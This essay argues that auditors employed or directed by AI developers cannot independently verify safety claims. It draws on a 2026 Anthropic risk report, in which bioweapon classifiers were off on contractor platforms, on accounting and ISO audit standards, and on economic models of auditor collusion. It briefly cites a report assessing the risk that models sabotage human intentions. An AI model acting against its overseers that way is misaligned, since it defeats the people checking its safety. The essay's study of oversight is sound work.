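# Why an auditor on the developer's payroll cannot independently verify its safety claims

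## What it means to verify a safety claim independently

Companies that build advanced AI systems, called developers here, publish safety claims about them. A safety claim states that a system, safeguard or practice keeps some risk below a stated level. Governments, customers, insurers and users act on these claims, mostly without seeing the evidence behind them. Other industries handle this problem with audits, in which someone uses evidence to check a claim against stated criteria and reports to the people who rely on the result. An audit helps only if those people have a good reason to believe the auditor, and much of the dispute over AI auditing is about whether they have such a reason when the auditor works for the developer.

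### A claim from 2026 and what lies under it

Developers usually make their safety claims in a system card, released with a new model, or in a risk report, which covers the company's models and safeguards together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a typical claim in its *Risk Report* of February 2026. It considered whether individuals or small groups with limited resources would use its models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

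That rating rests partly on measurements of what the models can do. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent (give or take 13 points), while a control group with only the internet scored 25 percent. The ratio was 2.53, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It had already stopped arguing that models of that strength were too weak to be dangerous, and relied on safeguards instead. The main safeguards are classifier guards, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material in real time. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the guards, vets the customers it exempts from them, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained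 model) against theft.

To verify the rating, an auditor would have to check how much the models help a would-be attacker, how hard it is to get past the classifiers, whether any routes to the model bypass them, who holds exemptions and how well those people were vetted, and whether someone could steal the weights. Even if every answer were satisfactory, the auditor would still have to judge whether together they justify a rating of "very low". An outsider with an ordinary account can test little beyond how well the classifiers withstand attack. Even repeating the capability trial requires the developer's help, because the trial used a version of the model that the public cannot get.

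The question about routes mattered most because Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover every route to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled logging, so the traffic was never reviewed. Anthropic conceded that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it changed the rating for that month from very low to low.

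Some of this counts in Anthropic's favour. It published the gap itself, and its AI review of every human message from the period flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to probe the model, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. An outside auditor might also have missed the gap by accepting the company's own list of where its models run. Testing the model would never have revealed it, and neither would testing the classifiers, which may have worked perfectly wherever they were switched on. Finding it required access to the company's internal systems and a habit of asking what the company had left off its list.

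### Why outsiders cannot simply read the evidence

Most published evidence about the safety of leading AI models comes from the developers, and much of the information relevant to their claims stays confidential. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. When Anthropic (2025) redacted parts of an earlier risk report, it said the text would directly help people misuse the models or would expose commercially sensitive information for too little public benefit. A full description of how a bioweapons filter works would be an obvious candidate for redaction to prevent misuse.

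Publishing more therefore solves only part of the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders need someone to examine the confidential material on their behalf, and proposes rigorous third-party verification with deep and secure access to it. The paper observes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When a developer does give assessors access to more than this, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

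Demand for such checks has outpaced the rules for them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to confirm whether a promised slowdown in development was real. An evaluator is a person or body that tests AI systems or reviews a developer's safety practices, and an auditor is an evaluator that reports on a claim against stated criteria. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) pointed out that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit of an AI company involves. Older professions do have standards for who may audit whom, and most of the vocabulary comes from those professions.

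### The three roles in an audit

Accountants also audit things other than accounts, such as a company's report on its own sustainability. The international standard for that work is ISAE 3000. As set out in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), it requires every engagement to have at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner, or auditor, gathers evidence and expresses a conclusion. The intended users rely on that conclusion to make decisions. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists this three-party relationship among the five elements an engagement must have.

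Under the definition, an auditor's conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of users "other than the responsible party". A developer that commissions a check for its own information may learn a great deal from it, but nobody else receives any assurance. The standard allows the responsible party to hire the auditor and to be one of the report's users, but not the only one. If they agree to apply the standard's principles to a check with no other user, the auditor's report must include a notice restricting its use to the responsible party.

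The auditor cannot be the responsible party. The responsible party and the users can belong to the same company, as when a supervisory board wants assurance about figures from the executives below it. The auditor is not among the roles that can share an organisation in this way.

For Anthropic's weapons claim, the responsible party is Anthropic, and the users include governments, customers and anyone whom a biological attack might reach. The auditor's role is clearer in another section of the same February report, where Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined that argument with the help of non-public material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, so users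 of the claim had more than Anthropic's word to rely on. The risk may still be very low, since this finding concerns only the argument, and a single disagreement doesn't prove that Anthropic's own staff would have approved the section.

### First, second and third party

Engineers and product certifiers classify checks by the checker's relation to the thing checked. The definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards bodies maintain for testing, inspection and certification.

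A first-party check comes from the person or organisation that provides the object being checked, or that is the object. Designers, owners and investors count as first parties, so an evaluator with a stake in the system under review would too. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a purchaser, a consumer group, or a regulator acting to protect the public. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

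In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, independence means freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, regardless of honesty, skill or good intentions. Impartiality is a separate term for objectivity about the outcome, which ISO/IEC explain as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A scrupulous employee may therefore be impartial in a particular case while still under the employer's authority, and an independent body may be biased.

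Under a note to the definitions, work that an outside body does on the provider's behalf and under its control is still a first-party activity. The note's example is an internal audit by a consultant who does not belong to the organisation. So a developer's check does not become a third-party one just because the checkers are not on its staff, if the developer still directs their work.

The vocabulary also classifies the resulting statements by who makes them. A provider's own attestation that requirements are met is a declaration, while a third party's is a certification. A developer's risk report is therefore at most a declaration, regardless of how much evidence accompanies it.

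### Verifying, testing and advising

Outside experts do several jobs for AI developers, and people tend to call all of them auditing. One of these jobs is testing, which ISO/IEC define as determining one or more characteristics of an object by following a procedure. In the February report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent on a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, where human experts had scored 22.1 percent. The result is a bit alarming, but it does not establish whether the risk of an attack is very low. Judging that risk also requires an account of who might attack and what would stop them.

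Government guidance for outside testers shows the gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, has issued guidance on automated tests of language models. The guidance, *Best Practice*, covers how to choose, run and debug a test, but not how to interpret the results or test safeguards adversarially. That is a sensible limit for a technical manual, but an evaluator could follow every step with Claude and still be unable to report whether the classifiers were running.

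To verify a claim is to confirm with objective evidence that it is true. ISO/IEC reserve the word for claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained. For claims about future use they speak of validation, which confirms only that a claim is plausible. In everyday use, verification covers both. Safety claims usually combine claims about the past with claims about the future. An auditor with the right access could determine from records whether Anthropic's classifiers ran on all traffic last year. The claim that no attacker will find a reliable way past them next year is a forecast. An auditor can examine the reasoning and track record behind a forecast, and should make clear that the audit covers only those.

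The auditor also needs criteria to measure the claim against. The accounting standard requires these to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, because without such criteria any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. Two people need to agree on what "very low" means before they can usefully argue about whether it applies. Even a good audit does not prove a claim. Accountants offer either reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, or limited assurance, where they do less work and report only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

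Advising is also different from auditing. In a consulting engagement, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants describes it, the adviser and client agree on the nature and scope of the work, and generally only the client benefits. In another arrangement, the client and accountant agree on a list of procedures, and the accountant reports the factual findings without drawing any conclusion. An auditor, by contrast, decides which procedures the evidence calls for and must extend them if something unexpected turns up. Anthropic consulted SecureBio and the professional services firm Deloitte on its view of the weapons threat, and Deloitte also graded the bioweapons trial. These outside experts provided advice and testing, but Anthropic drew the conclusion about risk itself.

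### Four positions that "on the payroll" can blur

People who check a developer's claims can have at least four kinds of relationship to the developer, which may or may not be the source of their income.

| Position of the checker | Who directs the work | Who pays | Party, as ISO/IEC use the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the developer | The developer | The developer | First |
| Contractor under the developer's direction | The developer | The developer | First |
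| Outside firm that the developer pays | The firm | The developer | Third, if the developer does not control the firm |
| Outside body that someone else pays | The body | For example a government or a foundation | Third, or second if it acts for users |

A checker's name or job title does not show whether the checker is independent. The same consulting firm may lend staff to work under a developer's managers in one contract and deliver its own conclusion in another, and only the contract terms distinguish the two arrangements. Access to confidential material is also a poor guide to independence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against human intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews alongside it, one by its own employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan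 Hubinger and one by METR. The reviewers differed in whom they worked for, but both groups could read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked both whether the removals were appropriate.

Strictly speaking, an auditor on the developer's payroll is the developer's employee. The developer hired the auditor, sets the salary, assigns the work and can end the job. An employee's check of the developer's safety claims is by definition a first-party check. A check by a contractor working under the developer's direction is also first-party, because the developer controls that work too.

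In a wider sense, "on the developer's payroll" includes anyone the developer pays, even an outside firm that otherwise runs its own affairs. Paying such a firm does not by itself give the developer control over it, and the accounting standard lets the responsible party engage the auditor. Payment does create a conflict of interest, but how much that conflict affects the auditor's findings is an empirical question. Regardless of the answer, an employee is not independent, because the developer directs the employee's work whatever the findings are.

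## Why an auditor's skill cannot make up for missing independence

A developer's own staff usually know its systems better than any outsider does, but this knowledge does not make up for their lack of independence. An audit helps its readers only when the auditor both finds the fault and reports it. Even if a company's engineers are the people most likely to spot a hole in its bioweapons filter, readers learn little from their approval of the filter when they seldom report the faults they find.

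### Finding a fault and reporting it

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), whose definition is widely cited in accounting research, defines audit quality as the market-assessed probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. For an AI safety claim, the equivalent of a breach is any fact that makes the claim false, such as a route to the model that the filter does not cover.

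Audit quality is the product *dr*, where *d* is the probability that the auditor finds a fault if there is one, and *r* is the probability that the auditor reports it once found. Skill, time and access to the system raise *d*. Independence raises *r*, and so can personal courage or the fear of getting caught. If either probability is very low, audit quality is low too. If *r* is zero, the audit is worthless to its readers even if the auditor finds everything.

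An auditor can have a low *r* without ever lying. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) notes that reporting becomes a problem when the criteria are ambiguous and people can disagree about what counts as an error or how large an error must be to matter. An auditor who finds a weakness and talks himself into calling it minor has, for the reader's purposes, failed to report it. A rating such as "very low" is ambiguous enough to allow this.

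### What a clean report is worth

A report is clean if it mentions no fault serious enough to make the claim false. How much a clean report should change a reader's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the report gives no information about whether the claim is true.

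Suppose that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the claim is true, there is no fault to find, so the report is certain to be clean. If the claim is false, the auditor reports the fault only after finding it and deciding to report it, which happens with probability *dr*. The report is therefore clean with probability 1 − *dr*, and

likelihood ratio of a clean report = 1 / (1 − *dr*).

The reader multiplies their earlier odds that the claim is true by the ratio to get their odds after reading the report.

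Simunic and Stein use a formula of this kind for company accounts. They ignore false alarms because they assume that an auditor whose tests wrongly signal an error will keep sampling and discover the mistake. In one of their cases, a reader initially puts the chance that the accounts are materially wrong at 20 percent, and the audit would catch 90 percent of such errors. After a clean opinion, the chance of an undetected error is about 2 percent. Their formula varies only the auditor's power to detect errors, which amounts to setting *r* at 1, and the results are very different when *r* is lower.

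### A worked example

A reader might think there is an 80 percent chance that a system is as safe as its developer claims. A skilled insider who checks the claim might have *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.3, while a less skilled outsider might have *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.95. These numbers are illustrative. Experiments on how payment affects auditors provide evidence about the size of *r*, but they do not give a value for an AI company's staff.

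Suppose that 800 of 1,000 such systems are safe and 200 are not. The insider finds the fault in 180 of the unsafe systems but reports only 54, and so gives clean reports to the other 146 unsafe systems. With the 800 safe systems, that makes 946 clean reports, of which 84.6 percent are correct. The outsider finds only 100 of the faults but reports 95, which leaves 105 unsafe systems with clean reports. Of the outsider's 905 clean reports, 88.4 percent are correct, so the outsider's approval is better evidence of safety even though the outsider missed half of the faults.

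| Checker | *d* | *r* | Likelihood ratio of a clean report | Probability that the system is safe, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled insider | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.37 | 84.6% |
| Insider with perfect skill | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.43 | 85.1% |
| Less skilled outsider | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 88.4% |
| Outsider with little access | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 83.2% |

Training the insider hardly helps. Perfect skill would raise the ratio only from 1.37 to 1.43, which is the limit set by 1 / (1 − *r*) when *r* is 0.3. Raising the insider's *d* from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.03 to the product *dr*, while raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.09. The insider's clean report becomes as informative as the outsider's when the insider's *r* reaches about 0.53, which is well above the 0.3 in the example but still below the outsider's *r*.

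Hiring more insiders does not raise the ceiling either if the same managers decide what all of them may report. A large team may find nearly every fault, but if management holds back seven findings in ten, the team can report only about three in ten, the same as the perfectly skilled insider in the table.

The same argument can favor the insider. If the developer gives the outsider so little access that *d* falls to 0.2, the ratio drops to 1.23, and the insider's clean report is better evidence. With *r* at 0.95, the outsider has to find at least 28 percent of faults to match the insider. An independent body that sees only the public product may well find fewer when checking a claim about internal safeguards, so the access AI companies give outside evaluators matters as much as the evaluators' independence.

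Economic models of bribery inside firms contain the same product. In *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011), owners hire a manager without knowing how able the manager is. An able manager can pass for a weak one and do less work for the same pay, a benefit economists call an information rent. An internal auditor obtains proof of the manager's ability with probability *p*. The manager can then offer the auditor a bribe to hide it from the owners, but secret payments are wasteful, so only a fraction *k* of the bribe benefits the auditor. To get the truth, the owners must pay the auditor as much as the bribe is worth to him, which is *k* times the rent.

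For a given level of output, the owners then expect to pay 1 − *p* + *pk* times the rent they would have paid with no auditor. This equals 1 − *p*(1 − *k*), which has the same form as 1 − *dr*, with the auditor's accuracy, *p*, in place of *d* and the difficulty of collusion, 1 − *k*, in place of *r*. If bribes pass without loss, *k* is 1 and even a perfectly accurate auditor saves the owners nothing. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) reach a similar conclusion for owners who cannot commit in advance to auditing. They show that an auditor can be useless if the manager can compromise the auditor's independence fairly easily, and that even very stiff penalties for fraud do not then make the audit worth having.

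### Why readers must discount an honest insider

The worked example included *r*, which readers do not know in practice. They see a clean report and a name. The insider who signed the report may be scrupulous, but readers cannot observe that.

Suppose that three in ten insiders report every fault they find, and the other seven report none. The average *r* is 0.3, as before. A clean report from an honest insider, who catches 90 percent of faults, deserves a likelihood ratio of 10, enough to raise the reader's 80 percent to 97.6 percent. But a reader who cannot tell the honest insiders from the others has to use the average, which raises it only to 84.6 percent. The honest insiders therefore lose most of the credit they deserve, even though the reader is not accusing anyone of dishonesty.

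An honest insider cannot make up for missing independence by describing how thorough the work was. Simunic and Stein argue that users cannot watch an audit being done, so they have no reason to believe the auditor's own account of it, including the usual statement that it followed accepted standards. They also cannot see the terms that management and the auditor agreed on. Users who trust an audit too much can underestimate the risk of an error. In one of Simunic and Stein's cases, a user starts with even odds that there is an error and believes that the audit catches 99 percent of errors when it catches 90 percent. After a clean opinion, the user thinks that the risk of an error is 1 percent, but it is 9 percent.

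The same difficulty arises when someone tries to pay auditors to be honest. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models an employer who cannot tell whether an auditor is honest. To deter bribery, the employer has to reward both honest and dishonest auditors for turning down bribes, even though the honest ones would do so anyway.

An outside auditor's character is as hard for readers to judge as an insider's. But readers can sometimes check the outsider's position: who chose the auditor, who can end the work, who sets its scope and who decides what to publish. A contract can settle these matters, and the parties can publish it. This is a good reason for rules on independence to concentrate on an auditor's position, even though readers ultimately care about the auditor's behaviour.

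### When an insider's word is still good evidence

Independence matters much less when an insider reports a fault than when they give a clean report. If the auditor never raises false alarms, a reported fault proves that the claim is false, even if they rarely report one.

The result survives in a weaker form when false alarms are possible. Suppose that an auditor wrongly believes there is a fault in 5 percent of safe systems, and is as reluctant to report a mistaken finding as a correct one. An adverse report then has probability 0.05*r* if the claim is true and *dr* if it is false. When one divides the second by the first, *r* cancels, and the strength of the report depends only on the auditor's skill. The insider's adverse report is 18 times likelier if the claim is false than if it is true, compared with 10 times for the outsider. A reader who began with a 20 percent suspicion that the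 system was unsafe should raise it to 82 percent after the insider's warning, but only to 71 percent after the outsider's. (The same false alarms slightly lower the ratios for clean reports, to 1.35 for the insider and 1.81 for the outsider, so the outsider's clean report remains the stronger.)

Readers therefore had good reason to believe Anthropic when it disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking classifiers had not run on its contractor platforms. They had less reason to infer that there were no other gaps, because a company may admit one fault and keep quiet about another. The argument supports only what the insider admits, and only when the admission is against the insider's interest. A report that a new model is alarmingly capable may not meet that condition, because it can promote the model as well as warn about it.

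Readers need little trust in an insider who hands over evidence that they can check themselves. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed how little trust they can need, and Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year. In Grossman's example, a monopolist sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and they can count them after the sale at no cost. The seller may be vague about the number but may not lie.

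If the seller states that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the seller gives no number, they conclude that the box is empty. Every seller who has more than the minimum does better by revealing the number, so buyers learn the true number for every box. This holds even for a seller who has no competitors and will never meet the buyers again, which Grossman chose as the case with the greatest temptation to mislead.

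When readers can check evidence this easily for themselves, *r* hardly matters. If a developer's employee publishes a test, the code for running it and the score of a publicly available model, readers can repeat the test and do not have to ask whether the employee is independent.

Few safety claims meet Grossman's conditions as fully as claims about a box of apples do. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the world's best ulcer specialist. That is hard to verify because it is unclear what "best" means. The doctor could explain the research behind the claim, but the patient might need four years of medical school to follow it. Similarly, it is unclear what "very low" means in a claim that the risk of catastrophe is "very low", and following the evidence for that claim takes expertise.

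Confidentiality also makes a developer's silence harder to interpret. Buyers can treat silence as bad news only if they know that the seller has the information and has no other reason to withhold it. If some sellers never counted their apples, a seller with an almost empty box can stay silent and pass for one of them. Similarly, a developer that publishes no result may have a bad one, may never have run the test, or may be withholding a good one because the details would help an attacker. Readers cannot assume the worst in every such case, so a developer can conceal bad results by staying silent.

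### What reputation and liability can do

An auditor with a lot to lose from a cover-up has a reason to report problems, even when the client pays. DeAngelo's theory of why large audit firms should be more independent depends on this. As Simunic and Stein summarise it, audit firms bid below cost for a new client and recover the loss in later years, when they know the client's books and can work more cheaply. The client can pressure the auditor by threatening to leave before it earns those later profits. But an auditor who gives in and gets caught may lose other clients too, so a firm with more clients risks more by cheating for one of them.

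An employee, by contrast, earns their whole income from one client and has no others to lose, although a reputation for candour may help them find another job. DeAngelo's argument therefore gives some support for trusting outside firms that the developer pays, provided they have many other clients, but very little for trusting the developer's own staff.

There is some evidence that concern for reputation keeps outside audit firms strict. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors were stricter with larger clients, even though those clients' fees matter most to them. Among companies that might have been in financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a going concern report, which warns that the company may not survive. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting adjustments that leave managers room to shape reported earnings. The paper interprets both findings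 as signs that auditors protect their reputations by being stricter where a failure would hurt them most.

Simunic and Stein go further and doubt that auditors differ much in *r*. An accountant who knowingly hides a material error commits fraud, and can go to prison and lose their licence. They think these penalties probably outweigh any concern about fees, so the chance of deliberate misreporting is about the same for every auditor. Auditors would then differ mainly in their ability to find errors. If the same were true for AI safety claims, skill would matter most and much of the case against insiders would fail.

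The objection probably does not carry over well, because it depends on personal penalties severe enough to frighten an auditor and on criteria clear enough to show that the auditor knew of a material error. Simunic and Stein themselves make an exception for ambiguous criteria. An engineer who judged a weakness in a filter to be tolerable, in a field with no settled definition of tolerable, would be hard to convict. But the objection does show that *r* need not stay low for insiders, since clearer criteria and personal liability would raise it.

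Liability can also fall on the developer directly. Grossman notes that when buyers cannot verify quality, a seller can still offer a warranty against an event that buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. A full warranty is expensive for a seller who knows the car is poor, so buyers can draw conclusions about the car if the seller offers anything less. A developer's promise to pay might serve the same purpose for ordinary harms from AI, but not for the catastrophes that safety claims often concern, because the losses could exceed everything the company owns.

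### Using an insider and an outsider together

Insiders tend to have the higher *d* and outsiders the higher *r*, so it makes sense to use both, most simply by reading both reports. If the two auditors' failures are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and clean reports from the insider and outsider in the example have a combined ratio of 2.61. Together, the reports raise the reader's confidence from 80 percent to 91.3 percent, more than either would alone.

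A better way is to use an external auditor to change how the internal auditor behaves. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model shareholders who rely on auditors' reports to write a contract with a manager who knows more than they do. The shareholders can use an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, or an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes. Kofman and Lawarree show that the best contract may use external audits at random.

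The other remedies for collusion have drawbacks. Shareholders could reward the internal auditor for exposing the manager, but the manager will pay up to the whole information rent to prevent exposure. To outbid the manager, shareholders must give the auditor the whole rent, which leaves them no better off. Punishing the manager more heavily raises the bribe the manager is willing to pay. Kofman and Lawarree therefore find that the greatest possible deterrence is not the best policy. Heavier fines on developers for false safety claims could similarly make an employee's silence more valuable to the company.

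Random outside audits cost less than bringing in an outsider every time. Suppose an insider gains the equivalent of one month's salary by hiding a fault and would lose twenty months' salary if caught. If an outside audit is sure to expose the cover-up, hiding the fault loses money on average once the chance of an audit exceeds 5 percent. If the outsider would notice only half of the faults, the chance has to exceed 10 percent. If the threat of an audit raises the insider's *r* from 0.3 to 0.8, the insider's clean report would have a ratio of 3.57 and raise the reader's confidence from 80 percent to 93.5 percent, before counting anything the outsider found.

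Using both an insider and outside auditors is therefore most attractive when the insider knows a great deal, outside audits are too expensive to run constantly, and the insider would lose much more by getting caught than they would gain by staying silent. If outsiders were cheap and equally well informed, there would be little need for the insider. *Collusion, shading, internal and external auditing in the simple hierarchical agency* (Suzuki, 2025) models the choice between internal auditors, external auditors and both as a similar trade-off, based on each auditor's accuracy, fixed cost and openness to collusion, and on the risk of "shading", in which people who feel badly treated quietly do less than their best.

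Kofman and Lawarrée later dropped the convenient assumption that an external auditor never colludes. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) describes two equally corruptible auditors who check the same manager at the same time. If their reports conflict, the one who told the truth can prove it and gets a reward, while the other gets a punishment. The manager cannot pay more than the whole rent in bribes, so two equal bribes can be at most half the rent each. If the reward and the punishment are both larger than half the rent, each auditor does best by telling the truth whatever the other does. The auditors must not be able to communicate, and repeated dealings make collusion more likely.

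Sending a second auditor only some of the time saves money but weakens the protection against collusion. If both auditors are corruptible, collusion can persist when they always know who came first, and also when they never know. Kofman and Lawarree find that the employer can prevent it by sometimes telling the second auditor that they came second, without letting the manager know whether they were told. An auditor who knew this would demand more to stay quiet than the manager could profitably pay.

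In all of these models, the people who rely on the audit also set its terms, including the rewards, the penalties and the timing of outside checks. The public has no such power over a developer's employees, because the management they audit sets their terms. A regulator, or a board committee that management does not control, could take the shareholders' place by deciding when outsiders come and by protecting employees who contradict their managers. If management decides when outsiders come, it can keep them away whenever they might find a fault, and the checks then give the insider no additional reason to report one.

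## Why a company cannot verify its own work

When an employee checks a developer's safety claim, the company is checking its own claim. The company can influence what the employee examines and reports. The employee may also make the same mistakes as the colleagues behind the claim, even if everyone is honest and nobody fears for their job.

### What the employer controls

Suppose a developer asks one of its engineers to check that its bioweapons filter runs on all traffic to its models. A manager writes the assignment and lists the routes to examine. If the list leaves out a platform, the engineer can complete the assignment flawlessly without checking that platform. The manager also decides which logs the engineer may read and how long the check may take. Senior staff comment on the draft and may question whether a weakness should be called "serious". The company decides whether anyone outside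 will see the report. After the check, it still sets the engineer's salary, decides on promotions and can fire the engineer.

An auditor has structural independence when the audited party does not control the auditor's job, pay, access, scope or freedom to publish. An employee in an ordinary post has no such independence from their employer. This matters even without threats, because the employee knows who will read the draft and who will decide on their next promotion.

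The employer controls an engineer's pay, promotion and dismissal, which affect how likely the engineer is to report a fault after finding it. The employer also sets the scope, access and time for the work, which affect how likely the engineer is to find the fault at all. An engineer's inside knowledge is therefore an advantage only as far as the employer lets the engineer use it.

The pressure is strongest when a bad result would delay a release. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often evaluate it too, and that their incentive to release it quickly may lead them to play down worrying results, consciously or not. Developers have also committed in published safety frameworks to pause if their safeguards are too weak for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who judge the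 safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate.

Staff may also own shares in the company. Schuett notes that Alphabet's share price fell by 9 percent, or about $100 billion in market value, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. An employee with $500,000 in Alphabet shares would have lost $45,000 on paper. Share ownership gives employees a reason to catch such mistakes before the public sees them, but much less reason to tell the public about a fault, because the news itself may lower the price.

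The people best able to check a safeguard are often the ones who built it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) warn in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors who come from a developer's technical or safety teams may audit controls they recently helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. Accounting codes treat self-review, or checking work that one did, designed or approved, as a separate threat to independence.

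### An approved report is the company's own statement

When a developer approves and publishes an employee's report, it is vouching for the report. The report may add detail to the original claim, some of which readers may be able to check, but it still comes from the same company. A reader who doubts what the company says about a filter has the same reason to doubt what it says about its review of the filter.

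Control over publication can mislead readers even when every reviewer is honest. An employee who finds 90 percent of faults and reports 95 percent of those will give a false claim a clean report 14.5 percent of the time, so a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 6.9. But suppose the company asks five such employees, whose oversights are independent, and publishes a single clean report if it gets one. When the claim is false, at least one of the five reports will be clean 54 percent of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.84. Readers see the same report in both cases and do not know how many others the company received.

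### The rule against judging one's own cause

Courts have dealt with a similar problem for centuries. The Latin maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua* means that no one may be a judge in their own cause. In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), officers of the London College of Physicians had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without the College's licence. The College kept half of such fines, and the judge Edward Coke objected that its officers could not be both judges and parties.

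In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a decision by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company he had ruled for. Lord Campbell said that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced him. The Lords then considered the lower court's ruling, which Cottenham had upheld, and upheld it themselves. They had therefore set his decision aside for a conflict of interest even though he had apparently reached the right result.

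The rule against judging one's own case applies because of the judge's position, so nobody has to prove that the judge was biased. James Madison explained in *The Federalist* No. 10 (1787) that a person's interest would certainly bias their judgment and might well corrupt their integrity. The same reasoning applies to safety claims, because readers cannot observe an employee's motives.

Still, a court's ruling binds the parties, so the law has to cancel one made by an interested judge. An audit report only informs its readers, who can give it less weight without ignoring it. Developers therefore have no reason under this rule to stop checking their own work, though everyone else has reason not to treat the result as an independent verdict.

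### Why another internal checker does not help

A company might respond by asking another team to review the first team's work, as Anthropic did for its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review of the report among the material METR received from Anthropic.

A reader who doubts the report because Anthropic employs its authors has the same reason to doubt the internal review. A third team could check that review, but Anthropic would employ that team too. Each new layer may catch mistakes, which is useful to the company, but an outsider still has to trust an employee, only a more senior one. This continues until the reviewer is someone the company does not control.

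### The case for internal checks

Developers have good reasons to rely heavily on their own staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, gives some of them in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on its members' practices. The Forum says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them, because internal teams know their systems and development processes in depth.

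The Forum also describes the limits of outside review. A reviewer who works from documents learns how the company intended a safeguard to operate, which may differ from how it operates in practice. The gap in Anthropic's filtering is a good example. The Forum adds that a review captures one moment and may soon be out of date. Outsiders may be unable to replicate a developer's tests exactly if doing so would expose sensitive techniques, and few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

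Developers usually bring in outsiders for open-ended assessments, in which the assessor chooses the methods instead of following the developer's. But the Frontier Model Forum says internal assessors can also take part if they have the expertise and are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that run the company's own capability and safeguard assessments. The Forum represents the companies it describes, so its assurances about their practices deserve less weight, but its argument about knowledge does not depend on those assurances.

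Large companies outside AI already use internal audit to put some distance between employees and the managers they check. In the strict sense, internal audit is a function that evaluates a company's risk management, controls and governance, is separate from operations, and reports to the board of directors. Schuett explains its role with the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide responsibility for risk. Staff who provide the company's products manage the risks, specialists, for example in compliance, support and challenge them, and internal auditors examine the work of both.

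Boards need an internal audit function because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that account, for instance by pointing out flaws in the method used to measure a risk.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the profession's current rules, give the board several powers that management would normally have over an employee.

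| Matter | Ordinary employee | Internal audit under the Institute's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Management decides | The board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit |
| Scope | Management sets it | The head of internal audit proposes a plan, which the board approves |
| Access | Management grants it | Internal auditors have a mandate for unrestricted access |
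| Self-review | No general limit | The standards presume a lack of objectivity about activities the auditor was responsible for in the past 12 months |
| Who receives the findings | Whoever management chooses | The board and senior management |

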